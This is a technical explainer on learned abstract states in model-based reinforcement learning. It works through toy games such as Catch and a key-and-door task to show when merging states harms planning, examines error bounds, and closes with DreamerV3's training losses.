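# Learned Abstract States in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and How to Inspect Them

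## How an agent plans over compressed states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A model-based agent does this using a model, which lets it predict what an action would lead to without taking it. In chess, the model is the rules of the game, which a programmer can supply. An agent that receives a video game as a stream of images usually has to learn the model from its own play, and predicting every future image pixel by pixel is slow. Many agents therefore compress each image into a small abstract state, learn how one state follows from another, and use those predictions to choose their actions. How well they play depends on what the compression keeps, which is hard to check because the abstract state is often a list of unlabeled numbers.

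A toy game called Catch illustrates these parts. A ball drops from the top of a screen 20 columns wide and 15 rows high. At every time step it falls one row and moves one column left or right, rebounding from the side walls. The player can move a paddle on the bottom row one column left or right, or leave it in place. Catching the ball earns one point, and the round ends when the ball reaches the bottom, caught or not.

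### States, actions and values

The standard description of such a game is a Markov decision process. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. In Catch, the ball's column, height and direction and the paddle's column are enough, which gives 20 × 15 × 2 × 20 = 12,000 states.

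A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the rewards to come, with a further factor γ for every step of delay. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action and E stands for the expected value. The sum also has a one-step form, the Bellman equation:

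Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γQ(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that the policy picks there. Planning rests on this second form, since it reduces the worth of an action to one predicted step plus an estimate of what comes after.

Suppose the ball and the paddle are both in column 5, and the ball is three rows above the paddle and moving right. The ball will land in column 8. The paddle gets there in time only if it moves right on all three steps. With γ = 0.9 and good play afterwards, Q(s, right) is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, while Q(s, left) and Q(s, stay) are both 0.

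### One decision, step by step

The agent receives an observation, here a screen image, instead of those four quantities, and one still image of Catch does not show which way the ball is moving. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) assume that a single image generally does not reveal the full state, so their agent, PlaNet, infers it from the history of images and actions. Moerland and colleagues list several similar remedies, including joining the last few observations together and using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next.

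The encoder is the network that turns observations into an abstract state. Assume for now that it works perfectly and outputs the four quantities: ball in column 5, height 3, moving right, paddle in column 5. From this abstract state, the dynamics model predicts the next abstract state and the reward for each possible action. A value function, usually another trained network, then estimates the rewards still to come from each predicted state. An action's score is its predicted reward plus 0.9 times the estimate for the state it leads to.

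| Action | Predicted ball | Predicted paddle | Columns to cover in the two steps left | Estimated value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | column 6, height 2, moving right | column 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay | column 6, height 2, moving right | column 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | column 6, height 2, moving right | column 6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The agent moves right, the game returns a new screen, and the procedure starts again from there.

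One step of prediction was enough in this case because the value estimate was exact. With a rougher estimate, it helps to look further ahead by feeding the predicted abstract state back into the dynamics model with a second action, and then a third. This is called a rollout, which *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes as recursive prediction under a candidate sequence of actions, for imagination or planning. In Catch, a three-step rollout from the position above reaches the bottom row, so there is nothing left to estimate. Rollouts require a predicted abstract state to be the same kind of object as an encoded one. Moerland and colleagues warn that if the predictions leave the space that the encoder produces, feeding them back makes the rollout diverge from the truth.

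Many agents also have a decoder, a network that turns an abstract state back into an image. PlaNet plans without producing images. It uses its decoder only during training, when the other networks learn from the difference between the reconstructed image and the real one.

### Searching at decision time or training a policy beforehand

The methods described so far use the model when choosing each action. PlaNet, for example, samples a batch of random action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and samples the next batch near the best sequences from the previous one. After several rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes the new image, and plans again.

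Board-game programs organise the same work as a tree. The current state is the root, and each action is a branch to a predicted state, which has its own branches. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and divides it into a search function, which looks ahead, and an evaluation function, which scores a position numerically, as the value estimate does. The older form of search, minimax, tries every move and assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply. Even in Catch, which has no opponent, a full tree from the top of the screen to the bottom has 3¹⁴ paths, nearly 4.8 million. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, samples the tree and deliberately leaves moves out. Each pass starts at the root, preferring branches that have scored well or that it has hardly tried, adds a new state at the end of the path, estimates that state's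 value, and averages the estimate into every branch along the way. After a fixed number of passes, the agent takes the root action with the most visits or the best average.

The other use of a learned model comes before the decision. The agent starts rollouts from states that it has already met, lets its current policy choose the actions, and adjusts the policy towards whatever the model predicts will pay. When it then plays the real game, it encodes the screen and applies the policy, with no search at all. Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, learns in this way. (Terminology wavers here: Moerland and colleagues keep the name "model-based reinforcement learning" for agents that also learn a policy or value function covering all states, which would exclude PlaNet, while Hafner and colleagues call PlaNet purely model-based.)

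A search focuses its computation on the current position and usually discards most of the result after the move. A trained policy responds immediately, but it also learns the model's mistakes and repeats them until further training removes them. A search also produces predicted states for each move, which a person can examine afterwards. A policy trained on imagined rollouts does not use predictions when it acts, so running its model forward shows an inspector what the policy trained on, which is not quite the same as the reason for the move.

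### Why agents compress

Images are large compared with the game states they show. The Atari 2600, the console for which *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) provides a standard test bed, has a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a palette of 128 colours. At seven bits per pixel, one image takes 235,200 bits. Everything that changes during play has to fit in the console's working memory, which holds 1,024 bits, about 230 times fewer. The comparison is a little unfair because the cartridge also supplies the program.

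Much of the picture may also be irrelevant to the task. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) gives the background of an image as an example. If Catch had a twinkling night sky behind it, two screens could differ in thousands of pixels and still require the same move. An agent that treated every distinct image as a new situation would rarely see the same one twice, so it could learn little from past experience. If the sky is removed, the agent can apply what it learned from one screen to others that differed only in their background.

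Planning over abstract states also reduces the computation needed for each prediction, which matters because a planner makes many predictions. PlaNet evaluates thousands of action sequences for each action it takes. This is practical because it predicts rewards directly from the abstract state, without generating images. The savings matter more as the number of possible sequences grows. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so there are about 3.6 trillion possible sequences of ten actions.

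A state abstraction is a function φ that assigns an abstract state φ(s) to every state s. Several states may share one abstract state, so there can be far fewer abstract states than states. An encoder takes observations as input instead of states, but it still defines a state abstraction, where φ(s) is the encoder's output on the screens the game draws for s.

### What compression can lose

Mapping two states to the same abstract state causes problems when they need different actions. Starre and colleagues call any such mapping perceptual aliasing, and they point out that it does no harm when the merged states behave alike. When they behave differently, the agent can no longer distinguish them, even if the screen showed the difference plainly.

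Suppose the encoder in Catch keeps the positions of the ball and paddle but drops the ball's direction. The earlier position, with the ball in column 5 and three rows up, now stands for two states. In one, the ball will land in column 8 and the paddle must go right; in the other, it will land in column 2 and the paddle must go left. An agent that decides from this abstract state alone has to guess which way to move. If both directions are equally common, its expected value falls from 0.81 to 0.405.

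It may well do worse than that, because the dynamics model also learns from the merged states. The ball's next column is sometimes 4 and sometimes 6. Moerland and colleagues explain that a deterministic network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average of the outcomes, which here is column 5. The model therefore predicts a ball that falls straight down, which never happens in Catch. A rollout puts the landing point in column 5, so the agent leaves the paddle where it is and misses every time. In games where the agent's own moves affect which of the merged states it meets, the average also shifts whenever the policy changes. Starre and colleagues conclude that an agent that treats abstract states as if they were a proper Markov decision process can end up with a policy far from the best one.

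### Readable states and latent states

The abstract state in the worked example consisted of named quantities that a person can understand. Designers sometimes build agents this way on purpose. One agent for the strategy game Tug of War plans over quantities such as base health and unit counts, so a player can look at a predicted state and judge whether it could happen. However, a designer has to decide in advance which quantities matter and may omit an important one, such as the ball's direction in the worked example.

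A latent state is an abstract state that a neural network has learned, a vector or a set of codes with no built-in meaning. For Catch it might be 32 numbers, with the ball's column encoded across a dozen of them and no single number standing for anything. Training determines what information the state keeps. MuZero is a program that runs tree search over latent states, and Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) write in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that its internal state has no environment meaning attached to it. If the latent state of such an agent lost the ball's direction, nobody would notice from looking at the numbers.

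### Encoding errors and dynamics errors

A wrong prediction can come from the encoder, from the dynamics model, or from both. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, keep the two apart with a definition for games without chance. Write r(s) for the latent state that the encoder produces when the game is in state s, f for the true transition and f̂ for the learned one. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is

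f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action.

The first condition is that predicting from the encoded state gives the same result as taking the real step and encoding the resulting state. The second is that the encoder r is injective, meaning that no two states share a latent state. The first condition is not enough on its own, because an encoder that mapped every state to the same latent state could satisfy it with a model that predicts no change.

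Both faults are easy to produce in Catch. An encoding error occurs if a bright star next to the ball makes the encoder register "moving left" for a ball that is moving right. Even a perfect dynamics model will then predict that the ball lands in column 2. A dynamics error can occur when the ball is in column 18, three rows up and moving right. The ball will pass through columns 19 and 20, rebound, and land in 19, but a dynamics model that has seen few rebounds might start from a correct encoding and still predict that the ball stays at the wall, in column 20. More practice with walls should fix this error. Practice would not fix the case of the ball that falls straight down, because the information was lost before the dynamics model received its input, even though the error looks like a failure of that model.

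An unusual code in a latent state is also not necessarily wrong. If an encoder records every ball one column too far to the right, that is an error when the abstract state has a quantity named "ball column". The numbers in a latent state aren't defined as columns, so the same shift is harmless as long as the dynamics model and the value estimate learned from the shifted codes.

Either kind of error can grow along a rollout. Let e₀ be the encoding error at the start, ε the most that the dynamics model adds in one step, and L the most by which the game itself can multiply a small difference in one step. After k steps the error is at most

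Lᵏe₀ + ε(1 + L + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

For a ball whose direction is known, L is 1 and the errors just add up. In a game where balls collide and small differences double at each step, the errors grow much faster. After three steps, an initial encoding error of 0.1 columns can grow to 0.8, and dynamics errors of 0.1 columns per step can add another 0.7. The total error of 1.5 columns is enough to miss the ball. For this reason, Moerland and colleagues doubt that one-step accuracy is a good measure of a model meant for longer plans.

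The second condition of Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider is stricter than necessary for good play. Suppose Catch kept a running score over many rounds. An encoder that left out the score would give the same code to states that differ only in points. The agent would move the paddle as well as before, but the model would not count as faithful. They require the full state because they want one model to work for different tasks. If the task changed to stopping at exactly ten points, an agent with that encoder could not do it.

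## Which states can be merged without harming decisions

An encoder for Catch can merge states that differ only in the running score without harming the agent's play, but merging states that differ only in the ball's direction ruins it. Researchers have proposed many rules for deciding which states can be merged safely. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts these rules into five kinds by what two states must have in common to be merged. Abel's doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), expresses all such rules as a yes-or-no test that every pair of states in the same group must pass.

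### A key and a door

A game with two states is enough to show a merge going wrong. In state K the agent has a key, and in state N it has none. The action "open" pays 1 in K and ends the game; in N it pays 0 and nothing changes. The action "fetch" pays 0 and leads to K from either state. With γ = 0.9, the action values under the best play are:

| State | Open | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| K (key) | 1 | 0.9 |
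| N (no key) | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Suppose the encoder leaves out whether the agent has the key, so that K and N become one abstract state M. A planner needs a single reward and a single set of transition probabilities for each action in M. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines these as weighted averages over the states inside M, with weights that add up to 1. With equal weights, "open" gives an average reward of 0.5 and ends the game half the time. If the agent keeps opening, the value v of M satisfies v = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × v, so v = 0.5/0.55 = 0.91. "Fetch" leads back to M and has a value of 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.82, so the agent chooses "open". When it is in N, it keeps trying to open the locked door and gets 0, although fetching the key first would have earned it 0.9.

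Changing the weights does not help. If K has weight w, "open" is worth w/(0.1 + 0.9w) and "fetch" is worth 0.9 times as much, so "open" is worth more for any w above zero. An agent that always fetched would do no better, because it would never open the door. Choosing between the two actions by coin toss at each step would earn 0.74 on average from N, but planning with M as an ordinary state gives no reason to randomize, since every Markov decision process has an optimal policy without randomness.

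Opening once in N and playing well afterwards reduces the return from 0.9 to 0.81, a loss of 0.09. The agent repeats this mistake at every step, so its total loss is 0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, which is the entire return.

Merging states produces the same averages when an agent learns from experience without planning. Q-learning moves each estimated action value towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimated action value in the next state. Singh and Jaakkola proved that, under suitable conditions, Q-learning on merged states converges to the solution of an averaged decision process, whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on how often the agent is in each underlying state.

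Suppose instead that the room's walls are sometimes red and sometimes blue, which turns the two states into four. An encoder that drops the colour merges K-red with K-blue and N-red with N-blue. Averaging changes nothing because the numbers being averaged are equal. The agent still fetches the key when it has none and opens the door when it has one.

### Bisimulation

The wall-colour merge satisfies the strictest of the five conditions, which Li and colleagues call model-irrelevance and others call bisimulation. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the standard definition. Two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

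R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a),

where P(G | s, a) is the total probability of landing somewhere in G. The second equation concerns groups, not single states, so the wall may change colour at random without breaking it. K and N fail the first equation at once, since "open" pays 1 in one and 0 in the other.

Equal rewards alone are a poor test of whether two states can be merged. In CartPole, a common benchmark in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues point out that predicting the sum of future rewards also requires the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. A slightly leaning pole that is swinging back has a different future from one at the same angle that is falling, so the condition on transitions prevents these two states from being merged.

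The definition of these groups refers to the groups themselves, but a simple procedure can find them. It first groups states that give the same reward for every action. It then splits any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other group, and repeats this until no group splits. In Catch, the first pass separates only positions in which the ball is one step from the bottom, since no other position gives a reward. The next pass separates positions two steps from the bottom, and so on up the screen.

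In Catch, a ball in column 5 moving right and a ball in column 11 moving left, both three rows up, will land in column 8. If the paddle is in the same place, the two states give the same rewards and lead to the same groups of states whatever the agent does, so they are bisimilar. The landing column can replace the ball's column and direction, which cuts the game's 12,000 states to 6,000 or fewer. An encoder that kept the landing column could therefore lose the ball's direction as a separate quantity and still support perfect play.

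Bisimulation does not merge mirror-image states, because it compares actions by name. For example, a ball heading for a spot three columns to the left calls for the opposite moves from a ball heading three columns to the right. MDP homomorphisms, a generalisation of bisimulation, can merge these two states because they can also match "left" in one state with "right" in the other.

### Four looser conditions

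The other kinds require only equal values or equal best actions, not equal rewards and transitions. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the five kinds and list what planning and Q-learning can achieve with each. Q* stands for the action values under the best policy.

| Kind | What merged states must share | Does planning find a best policy? | Does Q-learning find one? |
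|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | Rewards and the chances of reaching each group, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Qπ-irrelevance | The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q*-irrelevance | The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| a*-irrelevance | A best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| π*-irrelevance | A best action | Not always | Not always |

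Each condition implies the one below it, provided that "every policy" in Qπ-irrelevance means every policy that acts the same way in merged states. To see why, imagine that Catch has a night sky in which one star stays lit for a whole round, and that a policy moves left whenever that star is lit. Two screens that differ only in the star are bisimilar, but they have different values under this policy. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) uses a weaker version of Qπ-irrelevance, in which the values need to agree only for the policy being evaluated. Value equivalence, which matters for models such as MuZero's, also concerns a chosen set of policies, but it is a property of the model.

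In Catch, the looser conditions allow many more states to be merged. With h steps left, an action is worth 0.9 to the power h − 1 if the paddle can still reach the ball afterwards, and 0 if it cannot. If a paddle pushed against a side wall stays where it is, then with two or more steps left, the moves that keep the catch possible form one of five sets: all three moves, right or stay, right only, left or stay, and left only. With one step left, "stay only" replaces "all three", so there are still five sets. Q*-irrelevance needs 71 groups, one for each set at each of 14 heights and one for all lost positions. Under a*-irrelevance, positions at the same height can merge if they share a move that keeps the catch possible, which leaves 30 groups. For π*-irrelevance, three groups are enough, one for each move.

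The groups under Q*-irrelevance no longer form a proper Markov decision process. For example, in the group where all three moves are still good and five steps remain, moving left may lead to a position where every move is still good or to one where only "right" is good, depending on a distance that the group does not record. Starre and colleagues warned that agents that ignore this problem can end up with bad policies. It does no harm here, because whichever group comes next has the correct value for every state inside it, and the average of correct values is correct. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) makes the general point that near-optimal play is sometimes guaranteed even when the merged process is not Markov, and that dropping the Markov requirement allows much coarser merging.

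Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world that shows how the last three kinds differ. Each state consists of the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the colour and incurs a penalty of 1 plus the current colour number, and another raises the counter and incurs a penalty of 1. Q*-irrelevance has to keep the colour because the penalty for changing it depends on its current value. a*-irrelevance can drop the colour, since changing it is never the best action, and keeps X and Y. π*-irrelevance keeps only X because the best action depends on X alone. Walsh and colleagues report that standard planning over X alone produces a policy that is not optimal in the original grid world.

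### Why the right action is not enough

An abstraction can preserve the best policy and still mislead a planner. The key-and-door merge does not illustrate this, because K and N have different best actions and so fail all five conditions. We need a different game, in which the merged states have the same best action but that action's value differs between them.

Suppose a corridor leads to two rooms, each with a chest. In either room, the best action is to open the chest, which ends the game. The left chest gives a reward of 1 and the right chest gives 0.1. Entering the left room gives no reward, and entering the right room gives 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the value of going left is 0.9 and the value of going right is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

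Since the rooms share a best action, π*-irrelevance allows an encoder to merge them. The merged states can still represent the best policy, which is to go left and then open. With equal weights, though, the merged room is worth 0.55, so going left appears to be worth 0.495 and going right 0.595. The planner therefore goes right and gets a return of only 0.19. It would go right with any other weights too, because both routes lead to the same abstract room and only the right one gives a reward on entry. The planner makes this bad decision in the corridor, which the encoder did not merge with another state, so inspecting the merged rooms for conflicting actions would not have revealed the problem.

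Planning and Q-learning both fail here because they score an action by the value of the state it leads to. An agent that tried whole policies in the real game and compared their total rewards would get 0.9 for one and 0.19 for the other, so Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work with this kind of abstraction.

Under a*-irrelevance, the two rooms stay separate because their values differ. Merged states may still differ in the values of their inferior actions. The Q-learning estimate for such an action is then an average whose weights shift as the agent's behaviour changes, so it may never converge. Walsh and colleagues state that the estimate converges if the behaviour stays fixed, and that the action with the highest estimate is still a best action even if the behaviour changes.

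On this account, a\*-irrelevance is the coarsest of the five abstractions that is safe for planning, but it is hard to find. Testing whether two states share a best action and its value requires knowing the best policy, and an agent that knows the best policy no longer needs the abstraction in that game. Walsh and colleagues accept this requirement because they reuse the abstraction in related games. Bisimulation, by contrast, requires only one-step rewards and transitions, which an agent can estimate from play. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* uses conditions on the model for a similar reason, noting that it remains unclear how to derive abstractions that satisfy Qπ-irrelevance.

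These results may not fully carry over to neural networks. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that planning in a model estimated from merged states is equivalent to fitted Q-iteration with a value function that must be constant on each group of merged states. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits a value function to observed rewards plus its own previous estimates. A neural network's value function does not have to be constant on each group. For general classes of functions, the known guarantees required that the class contain Q* and that applying one Bellman step to any function in the class give another function in the class. Chen and Jiang conjectured that containing Q* is not sufficient by itself, but they could not prove it.

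### States that are nearly alike

Exact conditions rarely hold in practice, because two positions in a rich game hardly ever have precisely the same values. Abel and colleagues therefore allow an encoder to merge states whose Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that an agent following the best abstract policy loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy in the real game. The proof has three steps. The action values in the abstract game are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones. The action that looks best can therefore fall short of the truly best one by up to twice that amount, since the agent may overrate the first and underrate the second. Finally, the agent may suffer this loss at every step, and adding up the discounted losses contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

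For the key-and-door merge, ε is 0.19, the difference between 1 and 0.81. This gives a bound of 38, while the actual loss was 0.9. The bound carries no information because no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10 when rewards are at most 1. Abel and colleagues say their bounds are meaningless above this maximum. In their experiments γ is 0.95, so the maximum is 20, and the bound exceeds it when ε is above 0.025. Two of the abstractions they illustrate, for a taxi game and a random decision process, are above that threshold, with ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.5.

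In some games, states can be merged even when no difference in their action values is tolerated. In Upworld, a grid in which the agent earns rewards only at the top, all squares in a row have the same action values. Merging each row into one state shrinks a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide from 40 states to 10 without any loss, and widening the grid adds no abstract states.

Abel and colleagues also treat states with similar rewards and transitions, the approximate counterpart of bisimulation. Here the rewards may differ by ε, and so may the probability of reaching each group. The bound becomes

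2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of states in the real game. The number of states enters because the rule allows a discrepancy of ε for every group, and these can add up. For Catch with γ = 0.9, the bound is about 21.6 million times ε, so ε would have to be smaller than one in two million for the result to rule anything out.

### A missing factor

A tidier bound limits the total difference in transition probabilities, which removes the number of states from the formula. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs*, print one and credit it to lecture notes on state abstraction that Nan Jiang wrote in 2018. Let ε_R be the largest difference in reward between merged states, ε_T the largest difference in their transition probabilities summed over all groups, and R_max the highest reward. According to their theorem,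 the action values of the abstract game differ from the true ones by at most

ε_R + γ ε_T R_max/(2(1 − γ)).

A simple example contradicts the formula as printed. In it, two states each have one action, which leads back to the state it was taken in. The reward at every step is 0 in one state and ε in the other, so their true values are 0 and ε/(1 − γ). If an encoder merges them with equal weights, the merged state has reward ε/2 per step and value ε/(2(1 − γ)), which differs from each true value by ε/(2(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9 this error is 5ε. Both states lead to the same group, so ε_T is 0 and the printed bound is ε, which is smaller than the error whenever γ is above one half.

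The derivation shows what is missing. Call the largest error in the values D. By the Bellman equation, a value is one reward plus γ times the next value. Its error is therefore at most the error made in one step plus γD, the error inherited from the next value. From D ≤ (one-step error) + γD it follows that D ≤ (one-step error)/(1 − γ). *Model approximation*, a chapter of online notes, makes the same rearrangement for approximate models in general. The printed formula is the one-step error alone, and the complete bound is

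(1/(1 − γ)) × [ε_R + γ ε_T R_max/(2(1 − γ))].

For the two looping states this gives 10ε at γ = 0.9, which is above the true error of 5ε. The earlier paper by Zhang, Lyle and colleagues does include the outer factor in a related theorem. That theorem uses the reward error between each state and the merged model. This error is ε/2 here, so the bound is exactly 5ε.

Instead of setting a tolerance in advance, one can also measure how far two states are from being bisimilar. The bisimulation metric defines the distance d(s, s′) as the largest value, over all actions, of

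(difference in reward) + γ × (distance between the two distributions over next states).

The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn one into the other. Bisimilar states are at distance 0. The two looping states satisfy d = ε + γd, so their distance is ε/(1 − γ), which equals the difference in their values. The best values of any two states differ by at most d. Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues state this bound with an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is correct but unnecessary for the metric as they define it. Some of the encoders in the next section learn to approximate d.

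### Why the bounds are loose

With γ = 0.99, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) multiplies an error by 100, and three multiply it by a million. Each factor corresponds to a different worst case: a wrong transition loses the agent all the reward it could have earned in the game, the same error recurs in the same direction at every later step, and the agent chooses wrongly every time it acts. Any of these can happen, and the agent at the locked door did repeat its mistake forever, but a game in which all three happen together is unusual.

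The bound uses only one-step differences, so it can be the same whether errors accumulate or cancel over time. If the two looping states instead lead to each other, the agent receives rewards of 0, ε, 0, ε and so on. Merging them gives the same abstract state as before, with value ε/(2(1 − γ)). But the merged reward is now alternately too high and too low, so the errors nearly cancel and the value is wrong by only ε/(2(1 + γ)), which is about ε/4 when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.99, the complete bound is 100ε in both cases, while the true error is 50ε when each state leads to itself and 0.25ε when the states lead to each other.

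Even a large error in the values may leave decisions intact. The looping states have a single action, so the agent acts perfectly in both games. Errors affect play only if they reverse the order of the actions. They did in the corridor, but if the right-hand threshold had given no reward and the left-hand one a small reward, the agent would have gone the correct way with the same merge.

The bounds of Abel and colleagues hold for any weights on the merged states, which is another reason they are loose. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) derives bounds that depend on the weights and finds an advantage in weighting each state by how often a suitable policy visits it in the long run. An agent that learns from its own play weights states in roughly this way, so an error in a state it rarely reaches has little influence on the average.

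### Trading value for compression

An agent with unlimited data and computing time would have no reason to merge states if merging can only lose information. When data are limited, though, merging can help. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) explain that coarser abstractions have a higher approximation error but a lower estimation error, because each group of states collects more experience. They propose an algorithm that uses statistical tests to choose among candidate abstractions.

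In the analysis of Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples for the least-sampled pair of abstract state and action. If an agent has a million steps of Catch, spread evenly over 12,000 states and three actions, each pair gets about 28 samples. Merging the states into the 71 groups of Q*-irrelevance raises this to about 4,700, which makes the estimation error roughly 13 times smaller. That reduction could easily outweigh the error introduced by a slightly wrong abstraction.

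Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, treats the number of distinctions as something to be paid for. It gives the fewest bits a code can use while keeping its average error below a chosen level. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, notes that Abel and others applied it to state abstraction in 2019, using an expert's demonstrations to determine which distinctions mattered. Rosas uses a bisimulation-type distance instead and compresses actions as well as states. The method looks for the encoder that minimises

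I(state) + λ I(action) + βD.

I(state) is the number of bits that the abstract state carries about the real one, and I(action) is the number of further bits that the abstract action carries. D is the average distance between a real state-action pair and the pair that represents it. A small β gives more weight to compression and produces a few coarse groups. As β grows, the abstraction makes more distinctions, starting with those that reduce D most per bit. The encoder may assign a state to several groups with different probabilities, so the abstraction can change gradually.

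The best size for β depends on how much the agent has learned. Rosas proves that the error in the values is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two terms. One is the learning error, which measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract game. The other is the abstraction error, which remains no matter how well the agent solves that game. Refining the groups achieves little while the learning error dominates, so the rule is to start with coarse groups and refine them once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

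Rosas tested the method on three small games: Four Rooms, a navigation task; Taxi, in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger; and DoorKey, in which the agent must fetch a key to pass a door. The table gives the share of state-action pairs that each method kept. For the adaptive method, the share is based on an effective number of pairs, calculated from the bits used at the first point where the resulting policy was optimal.

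| Game | State-action pairs | Exact bisimulation | Exact MDP homomorphism | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20.1% | 13.3% |

Exact bisimulation merged nothing in any of the games, while the adaptive method reached optimal play with less than a third of the state-action pairs. Rosas explains that bisimulation preserves all information about values, including much that doesn't affect the best policy. This also explains why Catch has 71 groups, compared with several thousand under bisimulation. The savings came mostly from states in Four Rooms, mostly from actions in Taxi, and from both in DoorKey. These games are small enough to list every state, and Rosas presents the results as a proof of principle. An agent that learns from images would have to estimate both the distances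 and the learning error from samples.

A fourth game, SysAdmin, gives some idea of what such a compression retains. The agent looks after a ring of machines and may reboot one at each step. A machine is more likely to fail when its neighbours are down. A ring of N machines has 2ᴺ states, and the share of information needed for 99% of the full return fell as N grew. Rosas also measured how much information the abstract states carried about quantities a person would recognise. Averaged over rings of two to seven machines, they carried 1.20 bits about the pattern of failures among groups of three neighbours, 0.97 bits about the total number of failed machines and 0.82 bits about the longest unbroken run of failures.

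## Models trained to predict observations or their own next latent state

An agent that sees only screens cannot directly check whether two states are safe to merge, because that depends on the rewards and transitions of states it does not observe. Instead, it trains an encoder to reduce a loss, a number computed from recorded play. The choice of loss determines which differences between screens the latent state keeps. One common loss measures the error in a decoder's reconstruction of the screen. Another measures the error in the dynamics model's prediction of the next latent state, and needs no decoder. Neither loss includes the value of any action, so the latent state can keep information a planner doesn't need and lose information it does.

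### The Dreamer model

Dreamer, the successor to PlaNet, is the best-known family of agents that learn with a decoder. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third version, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of training settings. The latent state of its recurrent state-space model has two parts. One is a deterministic memory h, a vector that a recurrent network updates at every step. The other is a stochastic code z, a list of discrete variables whose values the agent samples from probabilities that a network computes. Six networks produce or use these two parts:

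| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | Previous memory, code and action | Memory h |
| Encoder | h and the current screen | Code z |
| Dynamics predictor | h alone | A prediction of z |
| Decoder | h and z | The current screen |
| Reward predictor | h and z | The reward |
| Continue predictor | h and z | Whether the round goes on |

In Catch, a single screen does not show the ball's direction. The memory can hold the ball's previous column, so h and z together determine the direction. While the agent learns from recorded play, the encoder computes z from the screen. A rollout has no screens, so the dynamics predictor predicts z from h, the sequence model computes the next h, and these two steps repeat. DreamerV3 trains its policy on such rollouts, with a horizon of 16 steps.

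The loss for one time step is

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep.

The first term, L_pred, is the sum of the errors of the decoder, the reward predictor and the continue predictor. The other two compare the encoder's distribution over codes, q, with the dynamics predictor's distribution, p:

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under q, which is zero when q and p are identical. Stop-gradient, written sg, means that training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant and does not adjust the network that produced it. L_dyn therefore moves the dynamics predictor towards the encoder. L_rep moves the encoder towards the dynamics predictor, which makes the codes easier to predict, but it has a tenth of L_dyn's weight.

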